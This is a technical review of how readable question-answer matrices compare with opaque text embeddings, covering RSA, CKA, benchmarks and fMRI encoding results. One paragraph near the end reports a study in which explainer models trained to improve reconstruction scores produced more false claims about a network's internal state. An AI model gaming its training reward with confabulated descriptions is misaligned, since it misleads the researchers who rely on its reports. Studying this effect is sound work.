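Imperfect least-squares predictions always vary less than the target. With an R² of 0.5, the fitted values of an unpenalised regression have half the variance of the target, and a ridge penalty narrows them further. This narrowing doesn't affect rank correlation, but it can change yes/no answers based on a cutoff. For example, if a taste rating above 3.5 counts as a yes, breakfast gets a yes from people's ratings but a no from the predicted rating. Systems that predict yes/no answers from an embedding, such as that of Sun and colleagues, could similarly produce too few yeses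 for rare properties.

Chen and colleagues also ran an RSA. They standardised each of the eleven columns and compared the Euclidean distances from the real ratings with those from the predicted ones, which gave a Spearman correlation of 0.54. Standardising cancels the narrowing within each column, but it also gives every column equal weight, however badly it was predicted.

Overlap between the questions also affects the result. Ratings for the foot, hand and torso correlate with each other at 0.67 to 0.87, so together they influence the distances about as much as one movement question counted two and a half times. For this reason, *The Primacy of Experience in Language Processing* leaves out the head and torso questions when it computes similarities from a comparable set of English ratings.

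### What these scores leave open

This regression predicts the ratings from the embedding, so it can't show what information in the embedding the ratings leave out. The RSA can't show this either, because it compares the real ratings with the predicted ones, which exclude anything in the embedding that doesn't help predict ratings on the eleven questions.

A regression that predicts embeddings from the eleven ratings can reproduce at most eleven directions of the embedding, so its R² can't exceed the share of variance in the embedding's eleven largest principal components. If the variance were spread equally over 300 dimensions, that limit would be 11/300, or 3.7%. Real embeddings have more of their variance in a few directions, which raises the limit, but eleven ratings chosen for their relevance to the body are unlikely to line up with exactly those directions. The high score for predicting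 sight from embeddings is compatible with almost any R² below the limit.

Adding questions raises the limit only if the answers differ enough. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) describes an example from the 1950s. Psychologists had people rate words on dozens of scales, such as warm–cold and ugly–beautiful, and three dimensions reproduced the ratings with surprisingly little loss.

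A larger set of ratings, published by Jeffrey Binder and colleagues in 2016, covers 535 words and 65 attributes, from visual properties to emotions. According to *Deriving Contextualised Semantic Features from BERT (and Other Transformer Model) Embeddings* (2020), they chose attributes they believed had counterparts in the brain. That paper predicts the attributes from embeddings, and *Identifying and interpreting non-aligned human conceptual representations using language modeling* (2024) does the same with 300-dimensional GloVe vectors. Predicting the embeddings from the attributes would measure the shortfall. This seems to be rare, although it needs no new data. The test would have to use held-out words, because even 65 unrelated columns would explain about 12% (65/534) of the embedding's variance on the fitted words.

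### When nonsense is predictable

In *Prediction is not Explanation*, Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025) tested how much can be learned about an embedding from how well it predicts human answers. They used BERT's input vectors to predict 62 of Binder's attributes and the McRae norms, a feature-listing set with 541 nouns and 2,526 features. They then repeated the analysis with altered answers, in one version replacing every rating with the difference in length between the word and the attribute's name (3 for "sun" and "bright").

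| Answers to predict | Binder, rank correlation | Binder, neighbours kept | McRae, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Real answers, predicted from themselves | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| Random features | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Differences in name length | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

The F1 score combines precision and recall for the ten features with the highest predicted values. "Neighbours kept" is the share of a word's ten nearest neighbours in the target matrix that are also its nearest neighbours in the predicted one.

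By rank correlation, BERT's vectors predict name lengths almost as well as they predict meaning. Herasimchyk and colleagues suspect that the many tied values are responsible, but there are other possible reasons. BERT's vectors may partly encode word length. The attribute names also have the same lengths for every word, so if the correlation is computed across attributes within each word, predicting the same average profile for every word would score well. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by computing a separate correlation across words for each question.

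The McRae scores are hard to interpret because the maximum is so low. Two thirds of the features belong to only one noun, so when that noun is held out, the model has no training examples of them. Even predicting the real answers from themselves gives an F1 of only 0.27. Replacing the category features with random ones, so that a raven might be labeled a fruit and a building, lowered the score only from 0.25 to 0.23. The drop was small because a noun has about 13 features on average and only a few of them name categories, so most of the answers hadn't changed.

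The neighbour score separates real answers from random features much better. Its value for random features is 0.19, about what chance gives for ten neighbours in a test set of about 53 words. Herasimchyk and colleagues conclude that these regressions detect a similar geometry, not knowledge of particular properties. An embedding might predict that ravens have wings because ravens are close to other birds. Such predictions are useful for filling in X, but will probably fail for exceptions, such as whether a penguin can fly.

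### One property behind many distances

If a regression can succeed through broad similarities between words, a geometric score might depend on very few properties. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (Iaia, Choksi and colleagues, 2025) examines one candidate property, concreteness, which separates words like "table" from words like "justice".

Forty people saw triplets of German nouns and picked the odd word out. The 40 nouns form 9,880 triplets, and each triplet got one judgement. The similarity of two nouns is the share of their 38 shared triplets in which the participant picked the third word. The task did not require participants to think about concreteness, which they rated only afterwards.

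The distances from these judgements correlated with cosine distances in all five embeddings tested, with correlations ranging from 0.14 for GPT-2 to 0.53 for word2vec. Differences in rated concreteness also correlated with the judgements, at 0.53 after controlling for word frequency, length and spelling. When Iaia and colleagues used ridge regression to predict each embedding from concreteness and subtracted the predictions, the embeddings' correlations with people's judgements fell by 20.6% on average, and by 26% for word2vec. Removing frequency, length or spelling similarity lowered the correlations by less than 7.6%.

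This regression predicts an embedding from an answer, but it uses only one property, and its purpose is to remove that property. The size of the drop is plausible. If word2vec and the judgements shared only concreteness, their correlation would be about 0.15, the product of concreteness's correlations with the judgements (0.53) and with word2vec (0.28). That is a little over a quarter of the actual correlation.

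About four fifths of the correlation remains after removing concreteness, so the results support a narrower claim than Iaia and colleagues' conclusion that people and language models converge on concreteness but not on other dimensions. Something else must account for the remaining correlation, and they tested only a few other properties. They also drew all 40 nouns from the cluster of related words with the widest range of concreteness, and included eight very concrete and eight very abstract nouns. This probably makes concreteness more important than it would be in an ordinary vocabulary, where topics differ more. Removing imageability, which correlates with concreteness at 0.93 for these nouns, produced a smaller drop, so the exact percentage also depends on which ratings one removes.

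Still, one property can carry a geometric score much further than this. Take an invented embedding with 81 uncorrelated directions, where one has 20% of the variance and the other 80 have 1% each. Suppose that a single rating reproduces the largest direction exactly. Its R² is 0.20, but its linear CKA is

0.20/√(0.20² + 80 × 0.01²) = 0.91.

If the coordinates are independent and normally distributed, Pearson RSA on squared distances gives the same value. The 80 small directions barely affect either measure, because both square the variances. The rating leaves 80% of the embedding's variance unexplained, far more than a score of 0.91 would suggest.

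### Adding dimensions one at a time

You can't tell from a single RSA score how many properties it depends on. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues investigated this in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024), using pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. They used 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements by people and simulated 20 million more from VGG-16, an image classifier. To simulate a judgement, they took the two images with the largest inner product in each set of three as the most similar pair.

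From each set of choices, the researchers learned a new representation in which every value is zero or positive and most are close to zero. These constraints tend to produce dimensions that people can name, such as "food-related", "round" or "green". The representation had 68 dimensions for the human choices and 70 for the network's. People named each dimension by looking at the images that scored highest on it. Raters found about 9% of the network's dimensions unclear.

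The 70 dimensions account for 84% of the variance in the image similarities computed from the original 4,096-dimensional layer. This directly compares the geometry of mostly readable columns with that of an opaque embedding, but the comparison favours the columns because they were derived from choices computed from that layer. A list of questions written in advance would probably need more columns to do as well.

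Across all object pairs, the similarities from the 70 network dimensions correlated at 0.55 with those from the human dimensions. To see how many dimensions this required, Mahner and colleagues ranked the network's dimensions by how well each correlated with its closest human counterpart, then added them in that order and recomputed the correlation each time. The first 40 dimensions accounted for 95% of the explained variance. A correlation of 0.55 explains only 30% of the variance in human similarities, so the 95% must be a share of that 30%.

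The curve shows that the agreement comes from more than a few dimensions. Fewer than 40 might be enough, because adding dimensions in another order might reach the same level sooner. The remaining dimensions can still hold information when the curve is flat. In the invented embedding with 81 directions, adding 40 of the small directions at their correct scale raises CKA only from 0.91 to 0.96, but raises R² from 0.20 to 0.60. Someone using a curve like this to choose the length of a question list would stop too early for any task that depends on small differences. Also plotting R² on held-out items and the score on an actual task would be safer.

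Dimensions with the same label can also differ in which items score high. Mahner and colleagues found a human dimension and a network dimension that were strongly correlated and both concerned animals. The human dimension was consistently high for animals, but the network's was very low for some animals and high for cages and mesh. A column of answers predicted from an embedding could have the same problem, so it is worth checking the column's highest- and lowest-scoring items before trusting its label.

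### Ratings and embeddings on the same task

None of these results shows which matrix is more useful for a given purpose. *The Primacy of Experience in Language Processing* compares the two on a behavioural task. Thirty-one people saw a word for 150 milliseconds, then decided whether a second string of letters was a real word. People usually respond faster when the two words are related. Each of 210 nouns appeared twice, after a different word each time, and the models were used to predict the difference in response time from the difference in similarity.

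Similarities based on 48 of Binder's attributes explained 27% of the variance in the averaged differences. The attributes still predicted the response times after controlling for any one of five word embeddings, including word2vec and GloVe, but none of the embeddings predicted them after controlling for the attributes. The five embeddings are fairly old, and the paper acknowledges that other models built from text might do better.

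The choice of questions mattered more than their number. Nine ratings of senses and actions predicted the response times better than twelve ratings of other properties, such as familiarity, musicality and darkness. This also suggests that ratings have no advantage just because people supplied them.

The 48 attributes do this well despite being coarse. *Decoding the Information Structure Underlying the Neural Representation of Concepts* (Fernandino, Conant and colleagues, 2021) found that they also outperformed word2vec and GloVe in predicting brain activity. The paper notes that a rating records how important colour is to a concept but not which colour it is, so lemons and strawberries could have nearly identical ratings for colour, taste and touch. This would matter little for response times if few word pairs depended on it, but a search for red fruit would fail.

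### How far raters agree

Every comparison with human ratings also depends on how consistent the ratings are. If a share ρ of the variance in the average ratings is reliable, even a perfect predictor of the underlying values can't have a correlation above √ρ with the averages. In the response-time experiment, the reliability of the averaged differences was 0.52, so the maximum correlation was about 0.72. The 48 attributes explained 27% of the variance, about half of the 52% that a perfect predictor could explain.

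For individual participants, the paper estimates a noise ceiling by correlating each person's results with the average of everyone else's. The ceiling was 0.147, and nearly all the models came close to it, so noise could easily have hidden small differences between them. Mahner and colleagues' human dimensions explained 83% of the total variance in a subset of the similarity judgements, but 91% of the variance explainable given the noise.

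For the Chinese ratings, Chen and colleagues report values of Cronbach's α, a measure of consistency between raters, from 0.70 for head movements to 0.95 for taste. Taking these values as reliabilities gives maximum correlations of 0.84 and 0.97. Taste has the most consistent ratings but the worst rank correlation with the predictions, so at first sight disagreement between raters can't explain the low correlation.

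But α can be high just because raters agree that a few words have a strong taste and most have none, even if they disagree on the order of the words near zero. The average standard error of a taste rating is 0.17 points, and most words lie within a single point of the scale, so a new group of raters would probably reorder many of them. The true maximum for the rank correlation is likely to be well below 0.97.

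The embedding also seems to predict one group's ratings about as well as another group's ratings do. Chen and colleagues' ratings correlated with an earlier set of Chinese noun ratings at 0.62 on average over the eleven questions, for the words the two sets shared. Their embedding-based predictions also correlated with their own ratings at 0.62. However, the two figures come from different sets of words, and the regression had the advantage of learning from the same raters whose answers it had to predict.

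When the ratings are the regression target, inconsistency in them limits R² to at most their reliability. When they are the predictors, it makes the questions appear to explain less of the embedding than they do. For a single rating used as a predictor, with independent errors, R² is the error-free value multiplied by the reliability, so the head-movement ratings, with a reliability of 0.70, would lose about 30% of their explanatory power. Doubling the number of raters would raise that reliability to 0.82 and reduce the apparent shortfall with the same questions.

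## Text benchmarks with model-answered questions

Language models can answer far more questions about far more texts than human raters can. Researchers have tested the resulting matrices mainly on text benchmarks, which are standard tasks with published scores for many opaque embeddings. For sentence similarity, the score is the Spearman correlation between people's ratings of how close two sentences are in meaning and the cosine similarities of the sentences' vectors. For clustering, an algorithm groups texts by their vectors, and the V-measure compares the groups with known categories. For retrieval, a system ranks documents by their cosine similarity to a query, and nDCG@10 is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. Benchmark scores below are multiplied by 100 unless they appear as decimals.

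### Scores beside those of opaque embeddings

Sun and colleagues tested CQG-MBQA's 9,614 questions on seven datasets for each task. Small classifiers predict the answers from the output of a frozen encoder, UAE-Large-V1. The results also include this encoder, under the name AnglE, so it is the natural choice for Y. The table shows averages.

| Representation | Sentence similarity | Clustering | Retrieval |
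|---|---|---|---|
| AnglE | 85.93 | 42.11 | 60.00 |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 | 82.31 | 43.07 | 62.14 |
| Sentence-BERT (newer version) | 80.02 | 38.87 | 51.50 |
| SimCSE (supervised) | 79.86 | 31.03 | 27.49 |
| GloVe word vectors, averaged | 62.74 | 26.44 | 24.71 |
| BERT | 54.81 | 28.26 | 11.21 |
| CQG-MBQA | 77.60 | 35.48 | 30.30 |
| Generic questions, same kind of classifiers | 65.20 | 29.02 | 17.03 |
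| Token counts | 56.22 | 10.61 | 23.95 |

The model-answered questions score 8.3 points below AnglE on sentence similarity (90% of AnglE's score), 6.6 points below on clustering (84%) and 29.7 points below on retrieval (only half). They still score higher than several older opaque embeddings on every task.

Retrieval probably suffers most because it depends on fine distinctions. The questions target differences between 5,000 clusters of about 1,400 texts each on average, so two documents from the same cluster may get nearly the same answers even if only one answers the query. BM25, a traditional method that matches words in a query with words in a document, scores 47.97, far above the questions' score.

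The gap also depends on the subject. On ArguAna, where the task is to find the best counterargument to an argument, CQG-MBQA scores 47.75 and AnglE scores 66.15. On NFCorpus, a medical collection, they score 9.74 and 38.65, and even token counts score 21.51. A general question set may have too few questions about particular drugs and diseases.

The row for generic questions comes from a reimplementation of QA-Emb's question generation, with 10,654 questions and the same encoder. Switching to these questions lowers the sentence similarity score by 12.4 points, more than the remaining gap between CQG-MBQA and AnglE. The row is not a result for the original QA-Emb, which asks a language model every question directly.

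### How many questions, and how specific

Oda and colleagues ran the same three tasks on four sets of questions, from broad to specific. Their retrieval average leaves out one of the seven datasets, which lowers AnglE's score to 56.19. These results use the default threshold of 0.5.

| Questions | Sentence similarity | Clustering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, from 40 clusters | 66.94 | 26.27 | 6.39 |
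| Level 2, 861 questions | 74.28 | 32.61 | 16.71 |
| Level 3, 3,462 questions | 78.77 | 36.93 | 27.29 |
| Level 4, 13,914 questions | 79.27 | 38.04 | 31.62 |
| AnglE | 85.93 | 42.11 | 56.19 |

Going from level three to level four quadruples the number of questions but adds only 0.5 points for sentence similarity and 1.1 for clustering. Oda and colleagues therefore consider level three the best compromise between performance and the number of questions a person has to read. That seems right for these two tasks, but level four improves retrieval by 4.3 points, or about a sixth. The broadest questions reach 78% of AnglE's score for sentence similarity but only 11% for retrieval, which fits the theoretical expectation that a question set fails first on fine distinctions.

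The number of questions matters less than their quality. On sentence similarity, the 861 questions at level two score 74.28, compared with 65.20 for the 10,654 generic ones. Sun and colleagues also found that sentence similarity scores level off at around 3,000 questions.

Small differences between such results call for caution, because two versions of CQG-MBQA differ by more than levels three and four do. Oda and colleagues' reimplementation scored 79.28 for sentence similarity and 38.16 for clustering, compared with 77.60 and 35.48 for the original. Their version kept 16,419 questions because they did not limit the number per cluster, and they trained the classifiers on fewer texts.

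The threshold also noticeably affects performance, which peaks near 0.3 on all three tasks and declines gradually above it. A threshold of 0.3 turns many doubtful cases into yeses, which seems to preserve some useful information about partial matches. But Oda and colleagues warn that if the threshold is too low, a person may disagree with many of the yeses. The threshold with the best task score therefore may not produce the most accurate answers.

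Comparing the broader question sets with random subsets of the specific questions, equal in size, separates the effect of specificity from that of the number of questions. At a threshold of 0.3, broad and specific questions did about equally well on sentence similarity. At 0.7, the broad questions did better, especially when there were few questions. At that threshold, the answer to a specific question is no for almost every text, so its column hardly varies. A short list of questions answered at a high threshold should therefore consist mostly of broad ones.

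### Tasks that depend on the layout

Sentence similarity is a task measure because the human ratings come from outside both matrices, but its formula is almost the same as that of RSA. RSA computes a rank correlation between the similarities in X and those in Y. Sentence-similarity benchmarks replace Y's similarities with human ratings and use selected pairs of sentences instead of all pairs. The score still depends on the similarities in X, so repeating a question nine times can change it, although the repetition adds no information.

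A trained classifier can give less weight to repeated questions and more to rare but useful ones, while cosine similarity weights every question equally. This puts X at a disadvantage, since Sun and colleagues describe AnglE's training as a way to improve on plain cosine similarity for comparing texts, whereas nobody tuned the layout of X's answers. Clustering and retrieval also use the layout directly in these experiments. Part of the 29.7-point shortfall in retrieval may therefore arise because unweighted cosine similarity makes poor use of information that X contains. The benchmark suite behind most of these scores also includes classification tasks that use trained classifiers, but neither group reports results for them.

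Benara and colleagues tried a partial remedy for retrieval. They took 4,000 queries and 5,210 documents from MS MARCO, a collection of web searches, and had LLaMA-3 8B answer 2,000 questions about each. They learned one weight per question, which could be negative, from a quarter of the queries. They scored the rest by mean reciprocal rank, the average of one divided by the position of the correct document. The answers scored 0.45, word counts 0.37 and BM25 0.77. BM25 and the answers together scored 0.80, so the questions seem to add a little information that word matching misses. The comparison doesn't include an opaque embedding, so it doesn't measure any shortfall relative to one.

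Their clustering experiment also lacks one, but it shows that removing questions can improve a layout. For each of four datasets, they subtracted the average distance between texts of the same class from the average distance between texts of different classes. This score averaged 0.095 with all 100 general questions and 0.191 after GPT-4 pruned them to the relevant ones.

To see why, suppose texts from different classes differ on 4 relevant questions and texts from the same class differ on 1. The Euclidean distances are 2 and 1, a difference of 1. If every pair also differs on 12 irrelevant questions, the distances become √16 = 4 and √13 ≈ 3.6, and the difference shrinks to about 0.4. A trained classifier could give the irrelevant questions a weight of zero. Removing questions can never raise the answers-to-embedding R² on the fitted items, so this R² could not have been higher for the shorter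 list.

### When the answers come from the embedding

In CQG-MBQA and the hierarchical version, each row of X is a function of the same text's row in AnglE, and the questions come from clusters of AnglE vectors. Some of the agreement between X and AnglE is therefore built in. For example, if AnglE places a text about horse racing too close to texts about gambling, the classifiers will tend to give it the answers of a gambling text, and both matrices will contain the same mistake.

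The embedding-to-answers regression is the most affected. A classifier of known form computed the answers from Y, so a flexible enough model can recover every one exactly. A perfect score would not be evidence that the answers are correct.

RSA has a similar problem, because it can give a high score to meaningless columns. Each column could come from a random direction in the embedding space, with a text getting a 1 if its vector has a positive inner product with that direction and a 0 otherwise. Two texts get different values with probability θ/π, where θ is the angle between their vectors. At a cosine of 0.5, the angle is 60 degrees, so the texts differ on a third of the columns on average, and at a cosine of 0.8 they differ on about a fifth. With 9,614 random directions, the standard error of these shares is about half a percentage point. The Hamming distances would therefore rank pairs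 of texts in nearly the same order as the embedding does, and Spearman RSA would be close to 1. The sentence-similarity score should also come close to AnglE's 85.93, well above the 77.60 of the readable questions.

When X is computed from Y, close geometric agreement between them isn't evidence that the questions have captured the meaning of the texts, because columns computed from random directions in Y can also agree closely with Y, and nobody could interpret those columns. Random directions would also easily pass a shuffling test, so a better baseline is the score of the same number of random directions.

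A matrix computed from Y also can't distinguish two texts with the same embedding, but it can still do better than Y on tasks that use distances. Tang and colleagues report a case of this with biomedical texts. Two of their variants use MedEmbed, a medical encoder, to find the 256 questions most relevant to a text. One takes the closest questions, while the other also avoids questions similar to those already chosen.

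| Representation | Clustering | Sentence similarity | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedEmbed | 44.58 | 86.99 | 49.37 |
| 256 relevant and varied questions | 44.90 | 79.66 | 41.10 |
| 256 most relevant questions | 44.88 | 75.60 | 38.03 |
| Same question set, answers from classifiers | 43.61 | 61.88 | 32.15 |
| CQG-MBQA | 41.07 | 54.97 | 26.40 |
| Bag of words | 19.84 | 68.78 | 20.14 |

In clustering, both variants score slightly higher than MedEmbed on average and on four of the five datasets. The average lead is only 0.3 points and may be chance. It could also arise because keeping the most relevant questions discards some of the variation within a topic, which can make groups more compact. A higher score for X than for Y on a distance-based task therefore doesn't prove that X contains information that Y lacks. In sentence similarity and retrieval, X is still 7 to 11 points behind. The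 sentence-similarity dataset has only 100 pairs, so a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.72 to 0.86.

Choosing varied questions helps most on the two tasks with the largest shortfall, which fits the earlier point that overlapping questions distort distances. The questions' subject matter also affects performance. Removing the medical concepts from the prompts that generated the questions lowers the varied version's retrieval score from 41.10 to 37.69.

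*LDIR* (Wang, Shen and Huang, 2025) helps show how much of the loss comes from replacing a long vector of real numbers with something simpler. It describes each text by its cosine similarity to 500 "anchor texts" that are far apart in the embedding. With AnglE as the encoder, LDIR scores 82.82 for sentence similarity. For retrieval, on the same six datasets as in the hierarchical experiments, it scores 46.68, compared with 29.97 for CQG-MBQA and 56.19 for AnglE. On each task, LDIR's 500 similarities recover nearly two thirds of the score that CQG-MBQA's 9,614 answers lose relative to AnglE.

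The number of dimensions is therefore not the main cause. The loss must come largely from the content of the questions, from errors in predicting the answers, or from reducing those answers to yes or no. Keeping the classifiers' probabilities would help separate these causes. Benara and colleagues kept them when predicting brain responses, which helped slightly. Anchors are harder to interpret than questions. In an example from Tang and colleagues, one of the three closest anchors for a patient with chest pain and a history of lung cancer was a horoscope for the star sign Cancer.

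Having a language model read the text and answer each question directly avoids most of this circularity, because its errors need not match the embedding's and its answers can contain information that the embedding lost. The answers and the embedding may still agree partly because both models learned from similar text, or because the questions came from clusters in Y.

In a test by Suresh and colleagues, direct answers beat an opaque embedding. Thirty-one people judged which of two concepts was more similar to a third. The majority agreed with the model-completed feature matrix on 86.2% of 1,424 triplets, and with FastText word embeddings on 60.4%, 25.8 points lower. The gap would probably be smaller on random triplets, because the researchers chose triplets on which the completed matrix and the original human one clearly disagreed, which favours cases where the completed matrix has a strong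 preference. FastText is also much older than the language models that supplied the answers.

### How accurate the answers are

Sun and colleagues report that their classifiers match GPT-4o-mini's answers 96% of the time on held-out texts. Since 88% of those answers are no, a classifier that always output no would match 88% of them. The classifiers reproduce 97% of GPT-4o-mini's yeses, but only 74% of the classifiers' own yeses match GPT-4o-mini's answers. They give about 1.3 times as many yeses as GPT-4o-mini, probably because training weighted an error on a yes 7.5 times as heavily as an error on a no. With predicted human ratings, a fixed cutoff could instead produce too few yeses.

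These figures measure agreement with a language model, which can be wrong. Suresh and colleagues checked model answers against 6,122 concept–feature pairs on which all human judges agreed. The combination of Flan-T5 XXL and GPT-4o reached a d′ above 3. This statistic combines the rate of correct yeses with the rate of false yeses, and a value of 3 would mean about 93% correct if false yeses and false noes were equally common. The test covers only clear cases, because it excludes the roughly 40% of the original pairs on which people disagreed.

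Language models answer less accurately when texts are longer and questions are harder. Benara and colleagues tested language models on 54 classification datasets whose texts averaged more than 50 words. Average accuracy was fairly high, but it was near 50% on the worst dataset, which was about mathematics research. They also trained a single small network to imitate a larger model's answers about ten-word passages, and it matched 88.5% of them.

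Treating a relevant question as if its answer were yes also causes errors. For the patient with chest pain, one of the highest-rated questions in Tang and colleagues' system asks about evidence of a bacterial infection affecting heart valves or cardiac tissue, which the text doesn't mention. The relevance-based versions still score much better on sentence similarity than the version with classifiers.

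### What wrong answers do to the scores

Suppose the four-text layout from the earlier example repeats across a large collection, and a language model gets one answer in ten wrong at random. The covariance between a column of answers and any embedding dimension shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8. The variance of the column stays the same, because yes and no are equally common. The geometric scores shrink by the square of this factor, 0.64:

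| Score for L and S together | Correct answers | 10% random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Spearman RSA | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| R², Y from X | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| R², X from Y | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Person label predicted correctly | 100% | 90% |

RSA starts at 0.95 here instead of 0.87 because the larger collection also includes pairs of texts at the same position. With many overlapping questions, independent errors partly cancel out, and all the scores fall less.

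Answering errors matter more for questions that apply to few texts. In the test of the CQG-MBQA classifiers, about 4% of the texts whose correct answer was no received a yes, and about 3% of those whose correct answer was yes received a no. For a question that applies to half of all texts, these errors reduce the variance it explains by about 14%. For a question that applies to one text in a hundred, the reduction is about 82%, because about four fifths of its yeses are false. The real loss may be smaller, because half of the test texts came from the cluster that inspired the question and many others came from neighbouring clusters, where mistakes are more likely. Still, false yeses probably contribute to the poor retrieval scores, since retrieval depends on rare, specific properties.

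These calculations assume that the errors are independent of Y. If classifiers predict the answers from Y, their errors depend on Y too. A false yes for a text close to the right cluster might make X more similar to Y. Replacing GPT-4o-mini's answers with the classifiers' predictions could therefore raise the geometric scores, even though 4% of the predictions differ from GPT-4o-mini's answers.

Consistent misreadings are also hard to detect geometrically. A column labeled as math research that actually tracks numbers and notation may still help predict the embedding. If the misreading produces a yes for almost every text, the column barely varies and has little effect on any of the scores.

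A related experiment suggests that optimising a geometric score can make this worse. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) studies a method in which one model describes a network's internal state in words and another reconstructs the state from the description. Training rewards better reconstruction. In three open models, false claims became more common as reconstruction improved, even though removing true claims from a description harms reconstruction more than removing false ones. These are free descriptions, not answers to fixed questions, but choosing questions and answers to maximise the answers-to-embedding R² would create a similar incentive. It would be sensible to check a sample of the answers against the texts separately.

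### The missing direct comparison

No published study seems to have computed RSA, CKA or an answers-to-embedding regression together with task scores for the same model-answered question set, though several come close. Suresh and colleagues have both matrices and a task, but they compare the geometry of their completed matrix only with that of the human one. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) uses RSA to compare model ratings of 766 words on 10 dimensions with human ratings, but it measures dissimilarities between the dimensions, not between the words.

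*Routing Without Embeddings* (2026) uses readable text features, found with regular expressions, to choose which language model should handle a prompt. It also predicts these features from embeddings. With the largest encoder, the average R² is 0.63 for ridge regression and 0.76 for a small neural network. With the small encoder MiniLM, it is 0.35 and 0.69, so linear regression alone would greatly understate how much information about the features that embedding contains. These results measure prediction from embeddings to features, not the reverse, and the features are not answers to questions.

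*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) tests written explanations of a network's internal features. A language model predicts the features' activity from the explanations, and the predictions replace the real values. Replacing all the features in one layer was about as harmful as setting the layer's output to zero. This test measures what the explanations miss, but it does not compare a geometric score with a benchmark score.

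Some published figures can partly fill the gap. The differences between CQG-MBQA and AnglE directly estimate the task shortfall for tasks that use distances. The match between the classifiers and GPT-4o-mini is, in effect, an embedding-to-answers score for direct answers. The classifiers' precision and recall imply a squared correlation of about 0.68 across all questions and texts. So AnglE contains much of the information needed for the answers, but this correlation doesn't measure how much of AnglE's information the answers contain.

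Sentence-similarity scores can't replace RSA either. If X's similarities have a rank correlation a with people's ratings, and Y's have a rank correlation b, then the rank correlation between X's and Y's similarities on the same pairs must lie between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

On one of the seven datasets, the STS Benchmark, CQG-MBQA scores 0.827 and AnglE scores 0.891. These scores are consistent with any RSA between the two from 0.48 to 0.99 on those pairs. No published score here limits the CKA or the answers-to-embedding R² as tightly.

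Sun and colleagues can't run the missing test on their existing direct answers, because GPT-4o-mini answered each question for a different sample of texts, which leaves most of the matrix empty. But they paid only about $31 for 10 million answers. At that rate, a complete matrix of 5,000 texts and the 3,462 level-three questions would cost about $54. One could then compute the geometric scores and the task scores for subsets of different sizes and subjects, and check whether both kinds of score rank the subsets in the same order.

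## Predicting brain recordings from answers and from embeddings

Answers to 35 questions predict some brain recordings as well as an embedding with thousands of dimensions does. This is surprising because 35 columns of answers can reproduce at most 35 of the embedding's directions. On text benchmarks, a model's answers to thousands of questions score below the embedding that supplied those answers.

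### How an encoding model works

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which rises a few seconds after nerve cells become active. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and records a value for each about every two seconds. An encoding model predicts these values from features of what the person hears. In this setting, the items are moments in a story. X holds answers to questions about the words just spoken, Y holds a language model's internal state for the same words, and the recordings form a third matrix with one column per voxel.

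In the study by Benara and colleagues, three people each listened to more than 20 hours of stories. The features at each moment describe the preceding ten words. Because blood flow lags behind the words, the researchers include 4, 8 or 12 delayed copies of every feature in a ridge regression. With eight delays, 674 questions produce about 5,400 columns. A LLaMA state with 4,096 dimensions produces almost 33,000, more than the 27,449 time points in the training stories.

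Each listener's recording has about 100,000 voxels, which the researchers compress into 100 principal components before fitting. They convert the predictions back to voxels and correlate them with the recorded responses to two held-out stories (639 time points). The score is the mean correlation over all voxels, which is low for every model, partly because many voxels respond little to language.

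### From 674 questions to 35

The questions scored 0.116 on average over the three listeners. This was 5% above BERT, 7% below the best LLaMA model, and 26% above Eng1000, a readable baseline whose 985 columns record how often a word occurs near other words. The gaps to BERT and LLaMA are less than 0.01 in absolute terms. The 26% lead implies an Eng1000 score of 0.092, but Eng1000 averages 0.097 elsewhere in the same paper, which would make the lead about 20%.

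Increasing the number of questions from 376 to 518 raised the score only from 0.111 to 0.115. For one listener, S03, the elastic net cut the list to 29 questions, which scored 0.122, compared with 0.118 for Eng1000 on the same listener. This was about 87% of the score with all 674 questions. Even the short list has some repetition, since one question asks whether the sentence mentions a specific location or place and another asks whether it references one. The two have almost equal importance.

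Individual answers also have little effect on the score. When Benara and colleagues replaced the language models' answers with those of their small imitation network, about one answer in nine changed, but the average score fell only from 0.114 to 0.111. Each prediction combines many questions and many overlapping stretches of text, so single errors tend to average out.

Singh, Antonello and colleagues (2025) extended the approach in *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience*. They started with 606 questions and kept the 35 that a sparse regression selected consistently across repeated fits, a method called stability selection. These 35 questions cover subjects such as touch, space, numbers, planning and communication. They scored 0.097, which is 13.9% higher than Eng1000.

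They then tested the 35 questions on new data from the original three listeners and on five more people with about five hours of recordings each. The questions outperformed LLaMA by 12.0% with all the training data and by 43.4% with only five stories, about 75 minutes.

Answers to 674 questions predicted brain recordings less accurately than LLaMA embeddings in the earlier study, but answers to 35 questions predicted them more accurately in the later one. The questions, the selection method and the listeners all changed, so the reversal has no single obvious cause. The absolute scores aren't comparable across the studies either, since Eng1000 scored about 0.085 (0.097/1.139) in the later study and at least 0.092 in the earlier one.

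### The dispute over the comparison

In *Open review of Singh, Antonello and colleagues*, Nastase (2026) generally believes the results and would accept that the 35 questions perform about as well as language-model embeddings and are easier to interpret. Nastase objects to the stronger claim that the questions perform better, and that they do so because they are interpretable. Singh and colleagues seem not to have published a reply.

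The average doesn't show that results differ among the three original listeners. LLaMA clearly does better for S03, while the questions do better for S01 and S02, but their advantage for S02 disappears when the comparison uses all voxels instead of 100 components. Nastase suspects that the compression may favour a small model, because every prediction is a combination of the same 100 patterns. Fitting components is not unusual, and *Independent-Component-Based Encoding Models of Brain Activity During Story Comprehension* (2026) does something similar to reduce noise. The compression probably isn't the whole explanation, because LLaMA beat the questions in the earlier study with the same kind of compression. Refitting both models to individual voxels would settle how much the compression contributes.

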